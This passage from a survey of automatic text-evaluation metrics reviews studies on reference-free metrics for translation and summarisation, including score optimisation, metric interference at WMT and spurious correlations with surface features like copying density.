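- For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the sentence from the document that raised the score most.
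- For COMET-QE, they used reranking. An existing translation model wrote several candidates, and COMET-QE picked the one with the highest score.

The translations came from the 2019 WMT competition, with 10 to 20 systems for each of 18 language pairs. The summaries came from two datasets of news articles, with 16 and 25 systems. In every test, the search procedure produced higher scores than any competing system. On German to English, reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, well above the best competitor's 0.347.

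These outputs scored much lower on other metrics. They were often average or worse on ROUGE and on BLEURT, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings. In one dataset, the summaries that maximised QuestEval were among the worst on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. However, Deutsch and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the optimised outputs, because a fair comparison would have required new ratings for all the competing systems too, which they considered too expensive. The experiments therefore show that high scores are easy to obtain, but not how good the resulting text is.

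Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, did collect human ratings. They used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to generate up to 1,024 candidate translations of each input in the WMT 2024 test set. They then selected the candidate scored highest by CometKiwi, a reference-free metric trained on human ratings. Four bilingual annotators marked the errors in 50 English–Japanese segments per condition, then scored each segment from 0 to 100.

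| Model size (billions of parameters) | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Every model improved, the smaller ones by a great deal, so optimising a reference-free metric can produce better text. BLEU and chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with the reference, missed much of this improvement. Averaged over six language pairs, both scores peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. On these averages, neither metric ever ranked a small model with many candidates above a larger model with one, although the people who rated the Japanese translations often did. This weakens the case for using reference-based metrics, particularly ROUGE, as substitutes for human ratings in the earlier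 experiments.

The opposite happened with Icelandic, which the models wrote poorly and often mixed with other languages, such as Chinese. With more candidates, BLEU and chrF++ scores fell for every model except the largest, while scores from the trained metrics kept rising. One translation that CometKiwi selected from four candidates consisted largely of invented words. Reranking improves text only if the metric can detect the generator's errors.

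A simple model shows how selection can improve a text and inflate its score at the same time. Suppose a candidate's score is m = q + e, where q is its quality and e is the metric's error. Both vary independently among the candidates for one input and follow normal distributions. Choosing the highest m favours candidates with high quality, but also candidates that the metric happens to overrate. On average, the share of the score increase that is real is

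σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q² is the variance of the quality and σ_e² the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an increase of 2 points contains 1 point of quality and 1 point of error. The selection happens again for every input, so the extra point is a bias. A second metric with unrelated errors would show only the real improvement, while one that makes similar errors would show part of the false improvement as well.

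### Human references and pseudo-references

Deutsch and colleagues also scored the human references themselves. In German-to-English translation, only one system scored lower than the human translation on Prism-src. Nearly all the summarisation systems beat the reference summaries on QuestEval. The pattern was weaker for COMET-QE.

They suspect that training explains the difference. Prism-src's translation model and QuestEval's question-weighting model learned from the same kinds of data as the systems they score, and models that learn from the same data tend to write alike and make similar mistakes. COMET-QE, by contrast, was trained on ratings of translations that included human ones. If this explanation is right, a metric's training data matters more than its lack of a reference.

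The test also assumes that the human text was better. Deutsch and colleagues call this very likely, but it is no longer a safe assumption for translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. The annotators' tastes in style or wording may have contributed, and the professional translators also made mistakes. Still, a metric that ranks a current system's translation above a human one may be correct.

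In their last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues used the output that each search procedure had found as a pseudo-reference. They scored every system by its similarity to this text, using a reference-based metric, and correlated these scores with the systems' scores on the reference-free metric. The table gives Pearson's r at system level. QAEval, one of the similarity measures, checks whether a summary answers questions written from the reference.

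| Metric and search procedure | Similarity measure | Average r | Lowest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src, beam search (16 language pairs) | BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Prism-src, beam search | BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| COMET-QE, reranking (4 language pairs) | BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| COMET-QE, reranking | BLEURT | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| QuestEval, adding sentences (2 datasets) | QAEval | 0.88 | 0.86 |
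| QuestEval, adding sentences | BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| QuestEval, reranking | BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Deutsch and colleagues conclude from the high correlations that using a reference-free metric is roughly equivalent to comparing each system's output with the metric's own output. The lower correlations show that this result depends on the similarity measure, especially for summaries.

Even a correlation of 0.95 between a metric's scores and similarity to the pseudo-reference doesn't show that the metric is biased. Suppose people give three systems scores of 60, 70 and 80, a metric gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their outputs are 30%, 40% and 50% similar to the pseudo-reference. The metric's scores correlate perfectly with both similarity and the human scores. Good systems may resemble the pseudo-reference because it is a decent translation. To show harmful bias, a researcher has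 to demonstrate that the metric ranks systems that resemble the pseudo-reference higher than people do.

Agrawal, Foster and colleagues had made this comparison for Prism-src in 2021. As Deutsch and colleagues describe it, they measured each system's BLEU similarity to the pseudo-reference and checked whether Prism-src ranked the more similar systems too high compared with the human ranking. They found no such relationship. Deutsch and colleagues reply that their own correlations demonstrate a bias, and that the earlier study only found no evidence that it harmed the rankings. But someone choosing between systems needs to know whether the bias harms the rankings, and the later correlations provide no evidence that it does. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the problem extends beyond translation and summarisation, but they tested only those two tasks.

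### Metric interference

The evidence of harm is stronger when developers use a metric to build a system and then evaluate the system with the same metric or a related one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. Normally a metric scores an output h(x) that was written without it. With interference, the output itself depends on a metric M′:

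score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here r is the reference, if there is one, and M′ is either M itself or a metric with similar errors. The interference is direct if M′ is used to choose among finished outputs, and indirect if it influences training, for example through data selection. In data-to-text generation, interference can arise when the same LLM judge is used to guide how a system is built and then to score it.

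Pombal and colleagues tested one indirect and one direct case on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese. Some of their metrics use references and some don't:

- **With references:** BLEU, chrF (a character-based measure like chrF++), BLEURT, COMET, and the standard versions of xCOMET and MetricX.
- **Without references:** CometKiwi, xCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE. "QE" stands for quality estimation, the usual name for reference-free scoring in translation research.

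For the indirect case, they trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They chose the 80,000 either at random or by taking the highest-scoring translations under one of the reference-free metrics. These are the results for English to Chinese. Lower is better for MetricX-QE, and higher is better for the others.

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE | chrF |
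|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | **26.57** |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 24.04 |

In one of the four translation directions, each reference-free metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data selected with that metric. Pombal and colleagues present this as a general finding, but in the other three directions all three metrics gave their best score to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection. That model also had the highest chrF score in all four directions, although chrF was not used to select the data. The data selected with CometKiwi may simply have been better, so this experiment is weak evidence of interference.

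The direct case was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A model generates several candidates, and a reference-based metric compares each one with all the others. The system returns the candidate with the highest average:

average for y = (1/n) × Σ M(x, y, c)

The sum covers the n other candidates c, which serve as pseudo-references, so the system can use a reference-based metric without a human reference. Suppose a model writes three sentences about Chopin, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. The average similarity to the other two sentences is 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.80 for C, so the system returns A.

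Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per input with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and compared MBR with greedy decoding, which always adds the most probable next word. The English-to-Chinese scores are below, and lower is better only for MetricX-QE.

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | CometKiwi | MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 81.23 | 1.34 |
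| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 81.95 | 1.17 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 81.65 | 1.18 |

MBR with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, while chrF fell by about 3.5. The two reference-free metrics in the table also rose, as did the other versions of xCOMET and MetricX. BLEURT fell slightly. The metrics disagreed less in the other three translation directions, where chrF fell by about one point and BLEURT rose slightly.

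These averages can't show how much of the increase was false. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR, and the Japanese ratings above show that word-overlap scores can fall while quality rises. So they also compared the metrics on individual translations. When they compared a larger Tower model with the smaller one, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of inputs. When they compared COMET-based MBR with greedy decoding, the metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of inputs and in opposite directions for roughly a third. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET tended to rise.

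MBR with BLEURT had a similar but smaller effect on individual COMET scores, although COMET was not used to choose those translations. The two metrics correlate closely, at about 0.75 on single outputs, so replacing one with the other removes only part of the problem.

The same happened with LLM judges. For Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues ran MBR with Prometheus 2, a small open model trained as a judge. Its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore, another model trained to evaluate text, also gave much higher scores to the translations it had selected, and COMET and chrF fell again. Self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own model's text, can occur even when nobody has optimised the text for that judge.

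The most direct evidence comes from the human ratings of WMT 2024. Pombal and colleagues compared differences in COMET scores with differences in human scores for English to Chinese, for GPT-4 and for a Tower system that had used COMET-based MBR. They found the same distortion in the Tower system's COMET scores that they had found when comparing COMET with chrF. Because this comparison uses human scores, it avoids the main weakness of Deutsch and colleagues' experiments. But COMET uses a reference, so the evidence concerns optimisation in general, not reference-free metrics in particular.

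### Correcting the scores with MINTADJUST

The same Tower system came first in all 11 language pairs of WMT 2024 according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues used this case to test MINTADJUST, a method for correcting the scores of the metric that took part in building a system. It requires no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use the metric, and score them with the metric and several others.
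2. Train a regression model to predict the metric's score from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system with the other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the original score.

Suppose translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores usually get 85 from COMET. If a translation chosen with COMET gets 88, the method might replace the 88 with 85. This predicted score can still be too high, because the other trained metrics share some of COMET's errors.

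The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, the version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for statistical certainty, averaged over the 11 language pairs. It includes only comparisons between the Tower system and another system. The last column includes only comparisons with three strong competitors: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score | Uses references | All competitors | Strong competitors |
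|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | Yes | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | Yes | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MINTADJUST | Some of its inputs | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching from COMET to another single metric would have made the ranking slightly worse, even though COMET had been used to choose the translations. MINTADJUST had the highest averages, but it beat uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001 across all competitors and 0.007 across the strong ones. For Japanese to Chinese, MINTADJUST raised accuracy against the strong competitors only from 0.22 to 0.27. chrF reached 0.79 on that pair but averaged just 0.46 across languages.

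The choice of input metrics made a larger difference. A version that used only reference-based metrics, and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866 for all competitors. With only reference-free metrics, it stayed at 0.820. Pombal and colleagues compared many versions on the same data, so the best figure may be partly luck. The difference still suggests that references help correct interference, though they don't prevent it.

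### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The 2025 WMT competition repeated the pattern on a larger scale. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the systems automatically before the human results were ready. For most languages, the organisers averaged five scores after putting them on a common scale and limiting the influence of very poor systems. Three scores came from evaluators that worked without references (CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A), and two came from metrics that used them (MetricX and xCOMET). The organisers warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics. They had included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used the same judging method as a training reward.

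In the final results, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics for 15 of the 16 human-evaluated language pairs. In the human ranking, it was statistically tied for first in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, because Shy-hunyuan-MT was rewarded for high scores from a larger version of xCOMET and from the same judging method run with DeepSeek-V3. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

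The automatic ranking was still informative. Human raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second for English to Czech and English to Russian, and it was the best for 10 language pairs among systems restricted to public training data, open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Not every failure of the automatic ranking is evidence of interference. For Maasai, the ranking used only chrF++ and also put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters put it sixth.

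The separate scores for two language pairs show which methods disagreed with people. Higher is better throughout.

| Scored by | Uses a reference | Czech: Shy / Gemini | Egyptian Arabic: Shy / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | No | **0.658** / 0.633 | **0.658** / 0.552 |
| MetricX | Yes | **−5.5** / −6.2 | **−5.7** / −7.6 |
| xCOMET | Yes | **0.639** / 0.574 | **0.388** / 0.267 |
| Command A as judge | No | 83.7 / **83.8** | 76.3 / **79.5** |
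| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 89.4 / **91.5** | 75.0 / **84.5** |
| People | No | 87.1 / **88.7** | 3.2 / **60.6** |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, including MetricX and xCOMET, which used references. Both LLM judges ranked Gemini higher without a reference, as people did, although Command A's margin for Czech was negligible. If the lack of a reference were the main cause of the wrong ranking, MetricX and xCOMET should have done better than the judges.

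The judges nevertheless missed the size of the gap in Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and that reference-free metrics would probably overlook this because their input usually doesn't include the name of the target language. The judges' prompt did include it. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a failure to recognise the wrong variety, which can happen without any optimisation.

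The organisers couldn't afford to evaluate every system by hand, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair. Systems that weren't chosen kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system optimised for the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have humans evaluate all systems, except perhaps obviously bad outliers, and said it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems.

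References have also changed. WMT told participants in the 2026 evaluation task that any references would be "pseudo-references", meaning machine translations that people had corrected or that had gone through automatic selection and review. A metric that compares outputs with such texts may favour systems that write like the one that produced the reference, which is the bias that Deutsch and colleagues attributed to reference-free metrics. Human correction may not remove it entirely.

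Mistakes in the references can also change which system wins. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again after damaging the references in seven ways. For five types of damage, at most two of the 36 system pairs changed order. Swapping entities, such as names, reversed eight pairs under chrF and BERTScore, and two or three under xCOMET and MetricX. References in the wrong language hardly changed chrF's ranking but shifted the trained metrics' rankings.

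Reference-free judges may have their own difficulty with human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the 2026 systems without references, and considers two explanations for how it treated human translations. The judge may score polished translations higher than first drafts. Or it may penalise the freer choices people make when translating from scratch more than it penalises text that follows the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does. The developers had no human scores for these outputs when they made the comparison, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

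## Studies that correlate metrics with human ratings and with surface features

Most of the evidence for reference-free metrics comes from studies that correlate their scores with human ratings. The results are often favourable but hard to interpret, because a metric can match the ratings by measuring a surface feature that happens to correlate with quality in the outputs tested. The choice of systems in the test also affects which metric looks best.

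### Summaries, data-to-text outputs and dialogue

Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, compared three reference-free metrics with five reference-based ones on eight English datasets. The reference-free metrics were GPTScore, run with the old GPT-2 model; BARTScore, a likelihood metric that used a model trained to summarise news; and UniEval, a trained model that answers yes/no questions about a text. They used Spearman's correlation to measure instance-level agreement on coherence (good organisation), consistency (the output's facts match the input) and fluency.

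A reference-free metric had the highest correlation in 16 of the 17 tests. The table shows six of them, using UniEval's overall score.

| Dataset and quality | GPTScore | BARTScore | UniEval | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries), coherence | 0.41 | 0.41 | **0.54** | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.36 | 0.33 | **0.43** | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| SFHOT (hotel data-to-text), consistency | 0.22 | 0.22 | **0.27** | 0.22 | 0.09 |
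| WebNLG (triples), fluency | 0.07 | 0.33 | **0.57** | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue), coherence | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 | **0.26** | 0.10 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue), fluency | 0.09 | 0.03 | **0.40** | 0.29 | 0.17 |

References helped most in dialogue, where GPTScore and BARTScore had correlations between −0.03 and 0.09, while BERTScore, which uses references, reached 0.26 to 0.32. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the models behind the reference-free metrics can't account for all the good replies to a message, but a single reference covers even fewer, so this can't be the whole explanation. BARTScore's training probably matters too. Its correlation for consistency was 0.68 on summaries of CNN articles, the kind of text its model was trained on, but only 0.16 on summaries from XSum, another news dataset.

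The reference-free metrics had a smaller advantage in data-to-text generation, and on WebNLG only UniEval beat BERTScore. Sheng and colleagues think structured input is harder for the underlying models to interpret. They also note that WebNLG's references are worded much like the outputs, which favors similarity measures. Even BERTScore depends on the reference's wording. One question about dogs in hotels scored 0.93 against one reference and 0.665 against another with the same meaning.

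The study is weak evidence about semantic accuracy, because the researchers tested consistency on only two of the four data-to-text datasets, and no metric's correlation there exceeded 0.29. They also left out neural reference-based metrics trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT and COMET, which might have narrowed the gap.

All three reference-free metrics and BERTScore agreed less with people on the outputs of better systems. Some decline is unavoidable, since a good system's outputs vary less in quality and leave less for any metric to detect. For a new task, Sheng and colleagues recommend first collecting ratings of 50 outputs and treating a correlation above 0.3 as moderate agreement. With only 50 outputs, an observed correlation of 0.3 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53, so the check can catch a very poor metric but can't show which of two decent ones is better.

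### Whether references still help

A more recent test, in machine translation, covers many more metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 automatic evaluators that scored about 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, professional translators wrote references from scratch. The table gives averages over those 14.

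Soft pairwise accuracy measures system-level agreement. Segment-level agreement is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the evaluator ranked as people did, adjusted for ties. YiSi-1 compares the translation's word vectors with the reference's, much as BERTScore does. TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 model.

| Evaluator | Uses references | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
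| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | **0.849** | 0.489 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | **0.558** |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |

The fairest comparisons are between versions of the same evaluator with and without references. References improved both TASER and MetricX-25 at the system and segment levels, by 0.013 to 0.050. But GPT-4.1 tied for first place at ranking systems without references, so a strong judge may not need them for that purpose. On single segments, chrF and other simple comparisons with the reference beat every LLM judge. This reversed the pattern of recent years, and Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain it. The texts were longer and harder than before, and the competition covered more languages.

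They also checked whether the quality of the references mattered. Human raters had ranked the reference alone at the top in five language pairs and around the middle in three others. In the three pairs with weaker references, system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for chrF and BLEU, and 0.16 lower for YiSi-1. Several evaluators that used no references did better on those pairs than on the other five, by as much as 0.20. Reference quality can't explain that gain, so the two groups of languages must differ in other ways too. The drop for chrF is still what one would expect from poor references, especially since other evaluators improved on those pairs.

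In 2026, WMT again made references optional and provided none for Czech to Ukrainian, expecting that some participants would be unable to score that pair. The 2026 references are machine translations, so any benefit from using them cannot be compared directly with the benefit in 2025. The conference programme on Machine Translate lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

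Overlap with a reference was also useful in a study of air traffic control. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models play the controller in a transcribed flight. GPT-5.5 then rated 4,500 of their replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and an expert rated 180 of those. These are the Spearman correlations on the 180 replies:

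| Automatic measure | With the judge | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| TF-IDF similarity (word overlap, with more weight on rare words) | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-1 (single-word overlap) | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Of the four automatic measures, only ROUGE-L and TF-IDF correlated with either rater's scores. All four used the reference, so the study doesn't compare reference-based metrics with reference-free ones. The judge had also seen the real controller's reply, which may have raised its agreement with ROUGE-L. The judge's and expert's scores had a correlation of 0.67, but the expert could see the judge's scores while rating.

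ROUGE-L was much better at ranking the nine models, with a correlation of 0.93 with the judge and 0.81 with the expert. Its weakness on single replies could matter a great deal in this setting. Two replies scored 0.39 on ROUGE-L, but the expert gave one a 5 and the other, which told an airborne aircraft to taxi, a 2.

### Copied text as a substitute for faithfulness

A metric's scores can correlate with human ratings even when the metric doesn't measure what it is meant to. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of a dialogue dataset that contains only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker's scores would match human judgments of which replies are good, although it never checks whether they fit the conversation.

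They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric is spuriously correlated with the feature if, on that test set, its scores still correlate with the feature but no longer correlate with human ratings.

Their main case was the faithfulness of summaries, meaning that a summary states nothing its article doesn't support. The surface feature was density, the average length of the stretches of text that a summary copies from the article. A summary consisting of one copied eight-word sentence has a density of 8, while one that shares only isolated words with the article has a density of at most 1. Copying usually keeps a summary faithful, but density can't distinguish a correct summary from a wrong one that copies equally little.

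Durmus and colleagues tested two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The summaries came from 16 systems and had human ratings of faithfulness. FactCC was trained on automatically altered article sentences, and DAE on human annotations of words and the grammatical links between them.

| Measure | Correlation with people | Correlation with density | System pairs in the right order |
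|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% |
| Density alone | Similar to DAE | – | 81.0% |

A count of copied words therefore did as well as a metric trained for the task. The high correlations with density need careful interpretation, though. Copied summaries really are more faithful, so even a perfect metric would correlate with density. The human ratings' correlation with density was about 0.38, half of DAE's, which gives an idea of how strong a perfect metric's correlation would be.

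Random error in the ratings would lower that figure and could explain part of the difference. It could explain all of the difference only if real variation in faithfulness made up only about a quarter of the variance in the ratings.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much agreement remains when density is held constant. If M is the metric, H the human rating and D density, the partial correlation is

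(r_MH − r_MD × r_HD) / √((1 − r_MD²) × (1 − r_HD²))

With r_HD at 0.38, this gives about 0.15 for DAE, less than half its original correlation, and 0.18 for FactCC, about half. Both metrics apparently detected only a little beyond copying.

The weakness became serious when Durmus and colleagues looked only at systems that were both abstractive (writing new sentences instead of copying) and faithful, a group that included the best systems of the time. These systems had a density below 30 and a human score above 4.5 out of 5. Among them, FactCC ordered 38.3% of the pairs correctly and DAE 37.9%, compared with 40.5% for density.

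These pairs would have been harder for any metric to rank, because all the human scores lay within half a point of each other. But random error alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, and these metrics reversed the human order more often than they matched it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 16 systems.

### Training a metric to ignore density

Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric that could not easily use density. An encoder turns the article and the summary into a vector, from which one predictor estimates faithfulness and another estimates density. Training improves the density predictor as usual, but it reverses the signal that this predictor sends back to the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to make density hard to predict. In effect, it minimises

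L_faithfulness − λ × L_density

where each L is the error of one predictor, and λ rises gradually from 0 to 1. The encoder has to find signs of faithfulness that reveal little about how much the summary copied.

The new metric's correlation with density was only 0.28. It ordered 59.2% of the abstractive, faithful pairs correctly and 85.3% of all pairs. The same model trained on the same data without the density predictor ordered only 27.7% and 77.9% correctly. The improvement must therefore have come from discouraging the model from using density, so the comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than the correlations alone. Still, 59.2% is not far above guessing, and the method works only if the developer already knows which feature to suppress.

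A correlation study can show how well a metric predicted people's ratings of a particular set of outputs, which may be enough for someone who will use the metric on similar outputs from similar systems. It can't show which property of the text produced the scores, or whether the agreement will last as systems improve. For that, researchers need to change one property and keep the others fixed.

Sheng and colleagues tested how well metrics measure coherence by shuffling the sentences of good summaries. GPTScore and BARTScore most often gave the shuffled version a lower score. The word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR did so in far fewer than half of the cases, because shuffling sentences leaves most short word sequences intact.

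### Metrics that never see the input

Dialogue metrics had similar problems with length and fluency. Durmus and colleagues compared three trained metrics on TopicalChat, a set of conversations about given topics. A combination of a reply's length and its perplexity, neither of which depends on the conversation, agreed with human ratings better than any of the three metrics.

A metric's correlation with a surface feature can also change between datasets. Scores from USL-H, the most consistent of the three trained metrics, had a correlation with length of 0.51 on PersonaChat and −0.21 on DailyDialog. A length correction developed on PersonaChat would adjust scores in the wrong direction on DailyDialog.

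The WMT competition tests translation metrics alongside "sentinel" metrics that deliberately lack essential information, to show how well a metric can score without it. One sentinel predicts quality from the source text alone, and another from the translation alone. In 2025, the translation-only sentinel reached a segment-level agreement with human ratings of 0.494, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 0.489 and CometKiwi at 0.484, which both had access to the source. At the system level, it reached 0.572, well below GPT-4.1 but above CometKiwi at 0.526.

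Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels ranked low, as intended. That is true across the metrics as a whole, but it is less reassuring for CometKiwi. If a metric can't beat a model that isn't given the source, its agreement with human ratings is no evidence that it compares the meaning of the source and the translation. GPT-4.1's system-level result is evidence that it does make this comparison.

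UvA-MT, a likelihood metric, scored 0.466 at the system level, below the 0.509 of the source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of the same source the same score. UvA-MT's model was also an entrant in the translation competition, so the metric was partly scoring its own model's output.

The same competition included challenge sets, collections of examples that researchers design to expose particular weaknesses. Results on these sets showed that current evaluators can still overrate fluent text whose meaning has little to do with the source. Length and style also affect LLM judges, but controlled tests measure those effects better than correlations can.

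### How the choice of systems changes the result

Removing a few systems can change how good a metric appears. Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only translation systems that had probably not been optimised for any metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The translation-only sentinel's agreement rose the most, from 0.572 to 0.684, although it still couldn't detect a fluent translation of the wrong sentence.

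The best metric can also differ between datasets for the same task. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) correlated metrics with human ratings of relevance, which is whether a summary contains the source's main ideas. The table gives system-level Spearman correlations. GRUEN is a reference-free metric of linguistic quality, and the language-model judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash.

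| Metric | SummEval (news) | ArXiv (scientific papers) | GovReport (government reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LLM judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GRUEN | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| Weighted overlap with the source | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge and ROUGE-1 combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The judge did best on the news summaries, but ROUGE-1 did best on the government reports. The datasets differ in their documents, references and systems, so the table can't show which of these differences changed the result. The two sets of long documents are small, with 12 systems and 18 documents each. Combining a reference-based score with a reference-free one gave the most consistent results.

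The fourth row is Gigant and colleagues' own metric, which measures a surface feature by design. It counts how many of the source's most distinctive words and phrases appear in the summary, and it penalizes length. Its steady correlations show how closely word overlap can track human ratings on this task. When the researchers replaced more and more of the ArXiv references with random sentences from the source, ROUGE-1's correlation fell, while their metric, which uses no references, was unaffected.

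In translation, the usual tests of metrics favour adequacy (keeping the source's meaning) over fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, studied the balance between the two in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. The human score is almost exactly the sum of the penalties for adequacy errors and fluency errors, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Averaged over the datasets, the variance was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Adequacy alone put 96% of system pairs in the same order as the full human score, compared with 76% for fluency alone.

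In 26–33% of the pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so no metric could agree with both rankings. Adequacy has more influence partly because annotators and the scoring rules treat adequacy errors as more serious. Its influence also depends on which systems are in the test. If they are all equally fluent, a metric is not penalized for ignoring fluency.

To reduce the effect of system choice, Shayegh and colleagues assembled artificial systems from existing translations. Suppose ten systems have translated a set of texts. The first artificial system takes the most adequate translation of each text, the second takes the next most adequate, and so on down to the tenth. Ranking the translations by fluency score instead gives ten more systems. The twenty systems vary about as much in adequacy as in fluency.

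The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy, with its rank among 13 metrics in brackets. The researchers trained the metric AdequacyX only on adequacy errors, and retrained MetricX on the same kind of data with all errors included.

| Metric | Uses references | Original systems | Balanced artificial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | No | 0.889 (1) | 0.805 (7) |
| MetricX-24 QE | No | 0.888 (2) | 0.820 (4) |
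| AdequacyX QE | No | 0.885 (3) | 0.834 (2) |
| AdequacyX | Yes | 0.881 (4) | 0.847 (1) |
| MetricX, retrained | Yes | 0.862 (7) | 0.833 (3) |

The three best metrics on the original systems were all reference-free, but reference-based metrics came first and third on the balanced systems. Shayegh and colleagues attribute CometKiwi's fall to its preference for adequacy. Where the two qualities conflicted in the original data, CometKiwi agreed with the adequacy ranking in 78% of cases, compared with 58% for the retrained MetricX.

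This can't be the only reason, because AdequacyX was trained to ignore fluency errors and still came first in the balanced test. The artificial systems are also unlike any real one, so the new ranking may not be the right one for choosing a metric. Still, an evaluator who considers a wrong fact worse than an awkward sentence has good reason to prefer a test that gives adequacy more weight.

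## Controlled tests of bias in language-model judges

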